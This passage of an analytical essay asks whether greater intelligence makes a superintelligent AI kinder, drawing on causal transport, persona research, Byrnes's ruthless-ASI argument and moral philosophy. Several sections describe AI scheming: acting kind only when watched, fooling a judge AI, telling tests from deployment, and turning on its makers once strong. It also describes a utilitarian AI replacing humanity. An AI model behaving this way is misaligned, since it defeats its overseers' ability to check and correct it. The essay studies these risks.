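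Animals are a cleaner test because they can't organise, argue or vote. In a comment on *The Evil Vector*, Aaronson pointed out that people leave cows and pigs outside the moral circle even though the animals are presumably fully sentient. His dodo example is similar, since the sailors who wiped out the bird knew vastly more than it did.

Farmers now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten for every person alive. Most are chickens, and a typical meat chicken lives for about six weeks. The Sentience Institute, a research group, estimates that roughly three-quarters of the world's farmed land animals live on factory farms, as do about 99% of those in the United States. Fish farmers kill another 80 to 170 billion fish a year.

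These numbers grew while people were learning more about animals. World meat production is about five times what it was in 1961, while the human population has grown less than threefold. In 2012, a group of neuroscientists signed a declaration in Cambridge that mammals and birds have the brain structures that produce conscious experience. Better knowledge of genetics and nutrition also made industrial farming possible, by producing chickens that grow so fast their legs may struggle to hold them up.

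The treatment of animals has improved somewhat. The European Union banned the smallest cages for laying hens in 2012, and many countries restrict experiments on animals. Some research also suggests that intelligence makes people more willing to give up meat. In *IQ in Childhood and Vegetarianism in Adulthood* (2007), Catharine Gale and colleagues followed 8,170 people born in Britain in 1970 who had taken intelligence tests at age ten. By thirty, 366 (4.5%) called themselves vegetarian, and as children they had scored about five points higher on average than the rest.

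Each extra standard deviation of childhood IQ was associated with 38% higher odds of being vegetarian, or 20% after adjusting for sex, social class and education. For someone with an average chance of being vegetarian, the adjusted increase would raise that chance from 4.5% to about 5.3%. A diet chosen years later can't have affected childhood test scores, but the children's families could have influenced both.

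Clever people may give up meat for their health rather than out of concern for animals. Gale and colleagues were interested in whether diet could help explain why brighter children have less heart disease as adults. A third of the vegetarians also said they ate fish or chicken. The nine vegans scored about ten points lower than the other vegetarians, though nine people are far too few to support any conclusion. Cleverer people were only a little more likely to be vegetarian. About nineteen in twenty people with above-average scores still called themselves meat-eaters, so far too few gave up meat to change how the country farmed.

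Power doesn't explain everything about how the weak fare, either. The British Parliament outlawed cruelty to cattle in 1822, although cattle had no means of pressuring it. But the law punished people for beating their animals, which farmers had little need to do, and farmers could still slaughter as many as they liked. Abolition is the better example of people giving up a lot to help others, but enslaved people were also exerting pressure by rebelling.

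Knowledge has helped the weak when people already cared about them but didn't know what was happening, or when it reduced what people had to give up to treat them decently. It has helped much less reliably when the strong knew what they were doing and gained from it. In those cases the victims usually had to make the strong lose something by being cruel, and humans might have no way of doing that to a superintelligence.

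## Does the human pattern carry over to minds made by training?

All the evidence so far about intelligence and good behaviour comes from humans. Using it to predict how a superintelligence will behave means applying a relation found in one population to another, which is known as transport. In *External Validity* (2014), the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when researchers may do this.

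### Los Angeles and New York

In Pearl and Bareinboim's first example, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know how well it would work in New York, where people are older. If the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, the researchers can take the result for each age group and reweight it by the ages of New Yorkers:

P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × P\*(*z*), summed over the age groups *z*

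Here *x* is the treatment, *y* is recovery and the asterisk marks New York. The term do(*x*) means the researchers assigned the treatment instead of observing who chose to take it. Suppose the treatment cures 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. It then cures 16% of patients in a city where 70% of them are younger, and 22% in a city where 40% are younger.

Now suppose the researchers didn't record age. They recorded language skill, which has no effect on the treatment but tends to increase with age. If New Yorkers learn languages earlier in life, a New Yorker will be younger than someone in Los Angeles with the same skill, and will respond differently to the treatment. The researchers couldn't discover this from their records alone. They would have to know why skill and recovery went together, which is why Pearl and Bareinboim call transport "a causal, not statistical notion". If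 two populations have none of the relevant causes in common, researchers can't use a study of one to predict results in the other.

A person who scores 130 on an IQ test almost certainly depended on adults for years and grew up among other children, some of whom hit back. A machine with the same score has no such history. If that history is what makes high-scoring people behave well, the score alone is a poor guide to how the machine will behave.

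### Care multiplied by ability

A toy model makes the problem easier to see. Suppose the amount of help a person gives is

help = care × ability

In a hypothetical town, everyone's ability is either 1 or 2 and everyone's care is either 0.5 or 1.5, with all four combinations equally common. The help each person gives is their ability multiplied by their care. Ability and care are uncorrelated, but the more able people give 2 units of help on average and the less able give 1, so ability and help have a correlation of 0.53. A researcher who counted only good deeds could easily conclude that intelligence makes people care more. Findings about real people are somewhat similar, in that intelligence is more clearly linked to voting and giving than to compassion.

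The next table applies the same formula to minds that care different amounts. Negative care means wanting others to come to harm.

| Care | Help at ability 1 | Help at ability 2 | Help at ability 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −10 |

The formula holds in every row, but ability and help rise together only in the first. The correlation among the townspeople depends on their caring, so we can't use it to predict what will happen with a mind that might not care. The model also understates the harm that the indifferent mind in the middle row could do. People who drain a marsh to build houses have nothing against frogs, but they do the frogs more harm as they get better at draining marshes.

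The town's people don't care more when they are more able. But suppose that in another town they do, because a good upbringing produces both traits:

care = upbringing
ability = upbringing + training

"Training" here means whatever engineers do to raise ability directly, so for ordinary people it is zero. If upbringing is 1 for half the town and 2 for the other half, care and ability match perfectly. Someone who extended the line would expect a mind with an ability of 10 to have a care of 10 too. But if engineers add 9 units of training to a person with an upbringing of 1, that person's ability rises to 10 and their care stays at 1. A machine with 10 units of training and no upbringing has an ability of 10 and a care of zero. In Pearl's notation, with *E* for the average,

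*E*(care | ability = *a*) = *a*, but *E*(care | do(ability = *a*)) = average upbringing

The first average covers only the people in town who happen to have ability *a*. The second is the average we would get if someone gave everyone in town ability *a*, and it is the same for every value of *a*.

Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a similar problem in medicine. Once a trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug companies look for ways to lower cholesterol directly. A patient's low cholesterol may then come from a pill rather than from whatever kept earlier patients healthy. Similarly, AI companies raise test scores directly.

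Real life lies somewhere between the two towns. The comparisons of Swedish brothers suggest that intelligence improves conduct to some extent, mostly by helping people act on motives they already have. An AI would need motives that have the same effect before extra intelligence could improve its conduct in the same way.

### The giant rocket

In an online discussion of the orthogonality thesis, one critic complained that people who worry about superintelligence hadn't engaged enough with research showing that people with higher IQs are less violent and commit fewer crimes.

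A defender of the thesis replied that the argument from IQ and crime to superintelligence wasn't worth engaging with, because anyone who tried to write it down would soon notice the holes in it. The defender drew an analogy with rockets, where big ones are safer than small ones. The Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon, was less likely to blow up than the small rockets that new companies build, but nobody would throw together a rocket a hundred times its size and trust it to be safe.

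The critic reasonably replied that builders of big rockets spend more on testing because an explosion costs more when the rocket is bigger. Nobody tests clever people more thoroughly than others, so something else must explain why clever people behave better. If intelligence and goals are unrelated in machines, the critic argued, there should be some explanation of why they seem related in humans.

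That request is reasonable, as the rocket case shows. Because we know that testing makes big rockets safe, we know that an untested giant would be dangerous and that a well-tested one might be fine. For people we have only part of the explanation. Family background accounts for some of the link between intelligence and crime, and foresight probably accounts for more. Neither gives much reason to expect good conduct from a machine with no family and no fear of prison. But part of the link is still unexplained, and machines could turn out to share its cause. The defender was therefore too quick to dismiss the evidence altogether, although the critic needs to identify a cause that machines share before the evidence can provide much support.

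The rocket explanation may even apply to AI. If companies give their most capable models the most safety training, capability and good behaviour will go together for much the same reason that size and safety do in rockets.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that at least some people become kinder as they learn and reflect. In *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, on their book's website, they call this "a contingent fact about us", one that could have been otherwise, rather than an iron law of computer science. They distinguish what a mind wants from what it wants to want. A short-tempered father may want to be more patient, and understanding himself better may help him become so. An AI might also change its goals somewhat as it grew smarter, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect its preferences about its own goals to be as strange as the goals themselves, so it wouldn't change the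 way a maturing person does.

They illustrate this with an AI that wants only to build tiny titanium cubes. As it became smarter, it would get better at building cubes, but it wouldn't adopt friendship or justice as a goal, because that would produce no extra cubes.

The example assumes a goal with nothing human in it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves expect a real AI to have a large mixture of competing drives. If some of these came from people, the AI might mature in a partly human way. Today's language models learn most of what they know from people, so this is a serious possibility.

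### What models could inherit from human writing

People's values affect what they write, and a language model begins by learning to predict what people write. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen gives the example of a sentence that begins "Killing innocent people is". A language model will almost always finish it with something like "wrong", because people would. Heylighen then imagines asking a model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible. Even if the model could explain how to turn flesh into paperclips, he argues, it wouldn't suggest feeding people into the factory, because nothing in human writing makes that a plausible next step in a business plan.

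In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain how a model might inherit many traits together. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. To predict how a story continues, a model has to keep track of what the characters believe and want, so it learns to imitate a huge range of characters, real and fictional. Later training picks out one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to, and refines it. Each example in this training is evidence about what kind of character the assistant is.

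This would explain why models that learned to write insecure code also began praising Hitler, since someone who sneaks flaws into other people's software is probably malicious in other ways too. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, and it then said that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. The model seems to have inferred that its character lived in the nineteenth century. Training on essentially the same insecure code also didn't make the model malicious more broadly when the users in the examples explicitly asked for such code, so that writing it was no longer a sign of bad character.

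If Marks and colleagues are right, machines could acquire the human pattern without any upbringing. Suppose that people who solve hard problems tend to be kinder and that their writing reflects this. Training a model to solve hard problems might then make it kinder too, just as training it to write bad code made it cruel. The link can carry over only if it has a shared cause in people and machines, and human writing would supply one. This is the best argument that the link will carry over. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* goes further, arguing that the deep structure of human values will be part of any superintelligence descended from language models. Marks and colleagues, however, say they are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour their account explains.

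Among people, intelligence has little to do with caring about others, so even a perfect copy of the human link would be weak. A model might learn a stronger link than the real one, because it learns from what people write about clever characters, and Myers and Everett found that people expect clever characters to be good. But fiction also has many brilliant villains, and it is hard to guess which influence is greater.

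Human writing also contains the worst of human behaviour. *Current ML systems, like LLMs, probably possess primitive agency at best* includes a warning that a model can pick up deceit, flattery, greed and power-seeking from people. The same passage points to the history of autocracy, in which giving one person far more power than everyone else has nearly always ended badly. A superintelligence that inherited the human pattern in full would inherit these tendencies too.

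Heylighen also argues that values and intelligence can't be separated in any mind that has to deal with the real world. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns, so there are about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, and ordinary life offers far more options. A mind therefore has to ignore nearly all of its options without examining them. Animals rely on values for much of this filtering. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before it has learned anything about poison. Heylighen concludes that a mind with one rigid goal and no other values couldn't narrow down its options, and so could never be intelligent enough to take over the world.

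He is probably right that an intelligent mind needs some sense of what is worth considering, but that sense doesn't have to include concern for others. Chess programs beat every human player by concentrating on promising moves, and what makes a move promising has nothing to do with the opponent's welfare. A very capable AI might need thousands of similar shortcuts for deciding what to consider, and all of them could be based only on what works.

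Heylighen's article also gives a reason to doubt that the human pattern carries over to AI. He describes current AI's values as "acquired preferences", which lack the bodily drives that make human values persistent. Like Pinker, he finds it reassuring that AI has no evolved urge to dominate, but it also lacks any evolved urge to care for others.

### Describing oneself as kind

A model could learn how kind people talk without becoming disposed to act as they do. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *The Personality Illusion* by giving language models standard personality questionnaires. Models that had been through the later stages of training scored higher on self-reported agreeableness and lower on anxiety than models that had only learned to predict text. The trained models' answers also correlated with each other roughly as people's do. For example, models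 with higher self-reported conscientiousness also had higher self-reported self-control.

Han and colleagues then gave twelve trained models tasks adapted from psychology. One was a card game that measures risk-taking. Another tested whether a model would change its answer to a moral dilemma when shown the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. Only about 24% of the possible links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction expected from earlier research on people, and chance alone would give 50%. Instructing a model to be agreeable made it describe itself as far more agreeable but had almost no effect on how often it gave in to the user.

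So the human pattern carried over to the models' self-reports but hardly at all to their behavior. There was some sign that larger models were closer to people. The figure was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen model, though only the last was clearly better than chance. With twelve models, at least one would do that well by luck about a quarter of the time. Today's models are much more capable than any of these, so they might resemble people more closely. The study also looked at personality, not intelligence, and a link between intelligence and kindness could carry over even if these links didn't.

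Models can also acquire traits in ways that people don't. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) gave language models further training on text from different fields, then looked for features of the writing, such as sentence length and the share of commands, that might explain how the models' personalities changed. Mathematical writing, which often uses "we", seemed to produce an agreeable but unimaginative "Polite Lecturer". Few people become agreeable by reading mathematics, so if a model's agreeableness comes from the style of its training text, what psychologists know about agreeable people may not apply to it.

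### Training for results

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that imitating people makes language models fairly nice, but he doesn't expect it to last. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), he says he knows of only two ways an AI could find actions that work well enough to found companies or invent new sciences. It can imitate skilled people, or it can search for actions that achieve its goal. An AI that imitates people picks up their decency along with their skill. One that searches ignores anything its goal leaves out, so "it's bad to lie" can turn into "it's bad to get caught lying".

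Byrnes thinks today's models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and that imitation alone can't produce a superintelligence. To explain why, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position started with stone tools and invented writing, science and industry without outside help. For the models to do the same, something would have to decide which of their new ideas to keep. If it didn't check the ideas against results, mistakes would pile up. If it did, more and more of what the models knew would come from pursuing results and less from human writing, until, over the centuries, their original niceness was gone.

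The obvious objection is that humans also pursue results, well enough to have built a civilisation, and most of us aren't ruthless. Byrnes answers that evolution gave us social instincts. He hopes engineers can build an equivalent into AI and is working on this himself, but he says nobody yet knows how.

A commenter on the post was more hopeful and thought the chance of ending up with nice AIs was better than even. Developers already use character training to teach a model to behave in line with a written description of a good character, and they could keep repeating this training while the model learns everything else. The commenter added that people also learn in light of values they already hold, which often strengthens those values.

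In his reply, Byrnes argues that character training works only because, in human writing, people who promise to be honest usually go on to be honest. If every author who promised honesty had then lied, the same training would produce a model that lies. The further a model drifts from human writing, the less reason there is to expect it to act as it promises. Developers could have a separate AI that doesn't drift judge the model's conduct, but Byrnes expects a powerful learner to find ways to fool the judge.

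Another critic compared training with evolution. The critic argued that our ancestors did better if others saw them as good allies, and that this pressure produced people who really care about their friends. Faking that care for a lifetime is hard, and developers can watch an AI much more closely than people watch each other, because they can look inside it and test how it would behave in invented situations. Byrnes replies that a clever enough schemer could act as a kind mind would whenever someone might be watching. He thinks most people find it tiring to keep up a lie because they aren't sociopaths, and that the effort is more emotional than intellectual. The critic's argument is stronger if the tools for checking an AI improve as fast as the AI does, but much weaker if a superintelligence can tell a test from the real world, as Byrnes expects.

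Byrnes's claim about imitation has become harder to defend since he wrote the post. AI systems have now settled major mathematical conjectures that no human had settled, so they can go well beyond the writing they learned from, at least where answers can be checked. An optimist could point out that these systems began by learning from people. But if they went further because developers trained them on results, Byrnes's argument implies that their inherited decency is already under pressure.

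He has also said he would definitely be confused if a company trained a model on results alone, with no human writing, and it didn't turn out ruthless. He would probably be confused if a company trained a model so heavily on results that its written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language, and the model still behaved decently.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona account but still argues for pessimism. Suppose a robot running Claude wants to make coffee and there is a baby between it and the machine. A friendly character won't think of kicking the baby out of the way, and would reject the idea if it came up. But human writing contains no examples of real superintelligences, so an AI that became one would have to extend its character to choices that nobody has described. People's values develop as they learn new facts and reconsider what they care about,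 whereas the AI's would develop through enormous numbers of programming and mathematics problems, so there is little reason to expect the same values at the end.

One commenter answered that people who made themselves vastly more intelligent would have no example to follow either, so the problem is not unique to machines, though that does not make it less worrying. Another commenter doubted that a model would suddenly have to guess how a superintelligence behaves, because the motives it had picked up earlier in training would mostly persist as it became more capable. That would be good if those motives were kind, but human writing also has many stories of slaves who hide their hatred until they are strong enough to revolt. A model that had learned to play that part would seem kind throughout training and could later turn on its makers without any change in its character.

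## Would careful reasoning lead any mind to the same morality?

The hope that an AI will pick up decency from human writing depends on what its makers trained it on. An older hope doesn't. If some acts really are right and others wrong, a mind that reasons well enough might discover this for itself, whatever it wanted at the start. The argument has four steps:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would find them.
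3. Finding them would move it to act on them.
4. Its acting on them would be good for us.

The online essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* assumes that there are moral truths. It argues that intelligent minds would tend to learn them, as they tend to learn other truths, and that believing something is wrong is a strong motive not to do it. The essay concludes only that superintelligent minds are likely to be moral on this assumption, and accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip-maker could exist.

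### Are there moral truths?

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. For a realist, torturing a child for fun would still be wrong if everyone came to approve of it, just as the Earth would still be round if everyone thought it was flat. Anti-realists deny that any moral claims are true in this way. Some think moral claims express attitudes, much as booing does. Others think people who make moral claims are trying to state facts but always fail, because there are no moral facts.

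Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. Most philosophers could be wrong, but these results make it hard to dismiss realism as a superstition or to treat it as settled.

Realists also disagree about what moral facts are, which affects how much realism would support expecting a kind superintelligence. Some think they are natural facts, perhaps about what makes creatures flourish. A superintelligence could study those as it would study medicine, but it might not care whether creatures flourish. Others think moral facts are a separate kind of fact with authority over everyone. Such facts would matter more to a mind that knew them, but it is harder to explain how any mind could detect them.

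### Would a superintelligence find them?

Supporters of the argument often compare morality with mathematics. The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, points out that a human, an alien and an AI will all reach the same result if they prove a theorem correctly. If moral truths are like mathematical ones, the three have a decent chance of agreeing about morality too. Supporters add that people learn about prime numbers without physically encountering them. An AI that could take over the world would certainly know calculus, and supporters think it would be odd if it could discover every such abstract truth except the moral ones.

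But mathematicians can catch a mistake by finding the faulty line in a proof, and an engineer who gets the calculus wrong may build a bridge that falls down. A mind with mistaken ethics could keep building sound bridges indefinitely, so its success at engineering wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Philosophers' disagreements suggest that moral truths, if there are any, are hard to find. In the PhilPapers survey, 37% of respondents favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32% favoured deontology, which starts from duties, and 31% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Respondents could choose more than one of these theories. 48% said people may eat meat, while 45% chose vegetarianism or veganism. Respondents agreed more about some other practical questions, such as the death penalty, which 75% thought was impermissible.

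Human disagreement about ethics might only show that the subject is too hard for humans. Bostrom once compared our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. A superintelligence might quickly settle questions that have divided philosophers for centuries.

The philosopher Michael Smith gave a more precise reason to expect agreement in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his account, a person has a reason to do something if a fully rational version of her would want her to do it. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, knows everything relevant and has coherent desires. Smith claimed that all fully rational agents would have the same desires about what to do in any given situation. He was somewhat encouraged that moral argument has brought people to agree on questions such as slavery. He accepted that if rational agents wouldn't converge in this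 way, there would be no moral facts of the kind he had in mind.

Coherence alone seems unlikely to produce agreement. A mind that starts out wanting to make paperclips and one that starts out caring about people could each remove the contradictions among its desires, and the two would still be as far apart as before.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who seems to need more than coherence to be rational. The man cares about his future pain normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday, though he knows the agony will hurt as much as on any other day and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. Most people think this is irrational, and supporters of the argument conclude that a much smarter mind would recognize that and stop being indifferent.

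But the man has made no factual mistake, and his preferences are consistent. He may be irrational because he fails to respond to a real reason, but better prediction and planning wouldn't correct that. They would only help him move his operations to Tuesdays. If "intelligence" includes responding to every real reason, a superintelligence would be moral, but we would no longer know whether the machines engineers are building will be intelligent in that sense.

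Evolution gives another reason for doubt. Natural selection favoured parents who loved their children and groups that punished cheats, and it would have done so whether or not there were any moral truths. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argued that this leaves realists, who believe in such truths, with two bad options. They can say that evolution happened to push our values towards the truth, which would be a remarkable coincidence, or that our ancestors survived because their values were true, when a better explanation is that those values helped them raise children. Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that if people lived as hive bees do, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

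Realists can reply that evolution didn't select us for proving theorems either. It gave our ancestors a general ability to reason, which later let people discover far more than was useful on the savannah. That reply is fair for mathematics, but ethical reasoning has to start from something, and most of our starting points are the feelings that Street's argument puts in doubt. Without human writing to learn from, an AI would have no obvious place to begin in ethics, and if it did learn from that writing, it would inherit our errors.

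A commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* pointed out that even if unlimited intelligence would lead to moral truth, an AI just intelligent enough to overpower humanity could still be far from reaching it.

### Would finding them move it to act?

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers a superintelligence whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. If the true morality were the Ten Commandments, the AI could easily work out that killing everyone would break them. But Häggström expects its reaction to be "so what", since it cares only about Go.

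He then lists what would have to be true for morality to stop it. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and any such agent that learns it must be compelled to act on it. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, he says, the laws of nature ensure that anything sufficiently intelligent will strive for the good. He is sceptical but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk from superintelligence without removing it.

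Armstrong suggested that the truth might lie somewhere between the Tall Order and the orthogonality thesis. Minds that revise their goals might settle on one of several sets of goals, whichever is closest to the goals they started with. Engineers would then have to give an AI initial goals that are close to a good set.

The requirement that moral knowledge move a mind to act is a strong form of moral internalism. Internalists usually hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Externalists think someone could sincerely make that judgment and have no motivation to act on it. In the PhilPapers survey, 41% of philosophers leaned towards internalism and 39% towards externalism.

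The usual form of internalism is too weak for Häggström's purpose. It allows that a man who thinks he should give to charity might feel a slight pull towards doing so and buy a new phone instead. The essay on realism and orthogonality concedes in a footnote that other motives could outweigh the moral one even in a perfectly rational mind.

We also may not learn much about a superintelligence from internalism, even if it is true. When an amoralist calls stealing wrong but isn't moved at all, many internalists say he is only reporting what other people call wrong, not making a moral judgment. A superintelligence could likewise know everything about what people call right and wrong, well enough to predict and persuade them, without ever making a sincere moral judgment.

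Some philosophers have tried to close this gap by showing that an immoral agent contradicts itself. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant asked whether an agent could want everyone to act on the same principle as it does. A man who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it can't want this, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe such promises and he couldn't get the loan.

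Kant's argument for kindness is less secure. He imagined a prosperous man who would rather not help anyone. Kant admitted that a world in which nobody helps others is possible, but argued that the man can't want to live in it because he may need help himself one day. A superintelligence might have little reason to expect that it would ever need human help. Kantians could answer that every finite being is vulnerable to something, but humans might not be able to help with a superintelligence's vulnerabilities.

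Alan Gewirth made a more elaborate attempt in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He started from a fact that no agent can deny, which is that it acts for purposes. In simplified form, its reasoning should then go like this:

1. I act for purposes that seem good to me.
2. I can't achieve any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so I must have them.
3. I therefore have a right to them, and others ought not to take them away.
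4. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
5. Every other agent with purposes therefore has the same right.

If this argument works, a superintelligence that enslaved us would be contradicting itself. Critics have mostly attacked the step from needing something to having a right to it. A chess player needs her queen and will try hard to keep it, but she doesn't think it would be wrong for her opponent to take it. She can also see that he needs his queen just as much, and take it anyway. A superintelligence that thought about freedom and well-being this way could take ours without contradicting itself.

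### Ethics professors and psychopaths

If moral reasoning changes what people do, professors of ethics should behave better than other professors. In *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust gathered all the evidence they knew of, nearly all of it from their own studies. They had counted overdue library books, checked voting records, listened for slamming doors at conferences and sent professors emails that appeared to come from students.

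Across 17 measures, ethicists did the less respectable thing in 20.8% of 8,477 observations, and other philosophers did so in 21.1% of 9,568. The true difference probably lies between 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour and 0.8 points against them. Ethicists did clearly worse on one measure, the return of library books. Among books off the library shelf, 8.5% of ethics books were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books.

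These measures can't show whether ethicists fail to act on what they know, because ethicists may not know any more than their colleagues. Testing that requires a question on which ethicists and their colleagues hold different opinions. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, and found such a difference over eating meat.

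| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought regularly eating mammals was morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they never ate mammals | 27% | 20% | 14% |
| Said they gave at least 3% of their income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |

Ethicists were 41 percentage points more likely than professors in other departments to disapprove of eating mammals, but only 8 points less likely to have just eaten one, a gap that could be due to chance. The groups' rates of never eating mammals matched their opinions more closely, so belief may have had some effect. Ethicists also set a higher standard than other professors for how much the typical professor should give to charity, but were about as likely to report giving at least 3% of their income.

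Schwitzgebel and Rust warn that nobody outside their group has repeated this work, and that ethicists might be better in ways that are hard to measure, such as speaking gently to their children. People who worry about their own conduct may also be more or less likely than others to take up ethics. Still, if years of careful moral thought strongly improved behaviour, it is surprising that so many measures did not detect it.

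Psychopathic offenders are a more extreme case. The 14 men whom Cima and colleagues studied judged moral dilemmas much as other men did, and rated keeping promises and not stealing about as important. Their stress hormones didn't rise under pressure as other men's did, so it seems that people can give ordinary moral answers without ordinary emotions. But the researchers asked the men whether they would do the act in each dilemma, which is a question more about their own conduct than about right and wrong, and it is hard to fully trust what men with their criminal records say about their own conduct.

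Other researchers have found small differences. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 results from 4,376 people and found a weak but real link between psychopathy and moral judgment. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reaches the conclusion in its title. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a survey of Americans that suggested psychopathy involves both a different understanding of what society thinks is wrong and different personal standards.

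Intelligence seems to help people recognize which acts count as morally wrong. *Psychopaths and blame* discusses an experiment in which offenders sorted misdeeds into moral wrongs and breaches of convention, knowing that half belonged in each group. Intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in their answers. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict worse performance, but scores for the emotional traits of psychopathy did. Intelligent people can learn how others use the word "wrong" whether or not they care about doing wrong.

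Supporters of the argument can say that humans are weak-willed and a superintelligence wouldn't be. Weakness of will would explain why a professor who thinks eating meat is wrong orders a steak and feels bad about it, but not why someone knowingly does wrong and feels no conflict. A superintelligence could be like that second person.

### Would acting on them be good for us?

A superintelligence could find the moral truth, act on it faithfully and still be a disaster for humanity. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks imagines one that concludes that utilitarianism is correct, meaning that everyone ought to create as much pleasure as possible for all beings that can feel it. This AI would want us to be happy, but people take up space and energy. If machines could produce more pleasure with the same resources, the AI might decide that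 it should replace us with machines.

A human body runs on about 100 watts. If a digital mind could be just as happy on one watt, the power that keeps one person alive could support 100 such minds. On this theory, each person the AI spared would then mean a net loss of 99 happy lives.

Häggström discusses a similar case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). If pleasure is all that matters, a superintelligence should turn everything it can reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per kilogram. That would include human brains, which are far from the best arrangement. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and give up the rest of the accessible universe. The utilitarian would lose only about one galaxy in a hundred billion, but a strict utilitarian would want that galaxy too, so people would have to secure the compromise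 before giving up control.

Hendrycks doesn't think other moral theories are safe either. An AI that followed Kant would refuse to kill us or lie to us, but it might leave us living badly in a world designed by and for AIs. This may be too harsh on Kant, who thought people had a duty to help each other. Another AI might follow the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know who they would be in it. They would presumably choose rules that looked after whoever was worst off. But people who try this exercise rarely consider that they might be a cow, and an AI might likewise not consider that it could be a human.

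Some realists accept all this and say that if replacing humanity really would be best, we shouldn't object. Their position is consistent, but it no longer offers any reassurance. The utilitarian AI would fit a loose definition of benevolence because it cares about welfare for its own sake, but the people it replaced probably wouldn't consider it kind.

Most philosophers' moral opinions are less alarming. Fewer than a third of those in the PhilPapers survey favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. When asked about pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, 22% thought one should and 56% thought one shouldn't. If these opinions are a fair guide to the true morality, it probably forbids killing people to make room for happier ones.

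Supporters of the argument that careful reasoning would lead any mind to the same morality explain human disagreement by saying that humans are too limited to find the moral truth. If that's right, human opinion is a poor guide to what that truth contains, so supporters can't rely heavily on it to show that the truth protects humans.

### Would future people agree?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill ask a related question, whether most people with power will come to the correct moral view and act on it if humanity survives and has superintelligent advisers. Several readers of early drafts thought even a global dictator would probably do so. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that nobody, dictator or not, can be relied on to do this.

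People today seem to agree about a lot, but mostly about things like health and wealth, which are useful for nearly any purpose. They may disagree more once they have plenty of both and can pursue exactly what they value. For example, someone who values only pleasure might want to create minds in constant bliss with hardly any wishes of their own, while someone who values the fulfilment of wishes would see little value in those lives.

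Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot must still be close together after ten metres, but this doesn't tell us how close they will be after a hundred miles. If their directions differ by one degree, the gap grows from 17 centimetres to about 1.7 miles. On this view, humans agree as much as they do because they haven't yet reflected very far. The comparison assumes that nothing brings people's moral views back together as they reflect further, but moral realists think something does.

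Moorhouse and MacAskill consider what would happen with and without moral realism. If realism is true, the correct view may well strike most people as strange or even alien. Externalists would expect many people to learn it and ignore it. Internalists would expect people to avoid learning it, as some of us avoid conversations about how much we should give to charity. If realism is false, there is no single correct view for everyone to converge on. Even two utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that no one has ever had.

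The weakest part of this argument is the guess that moral truth would seem alien. If moral truth turned out to be close to ordinary decency, most people would have much less reason to resist it. An AI reasoning for itself might not have the comforts and habits that people want to protect, but it would have its own goals to protect, and those could be much further from moral truth than ours.

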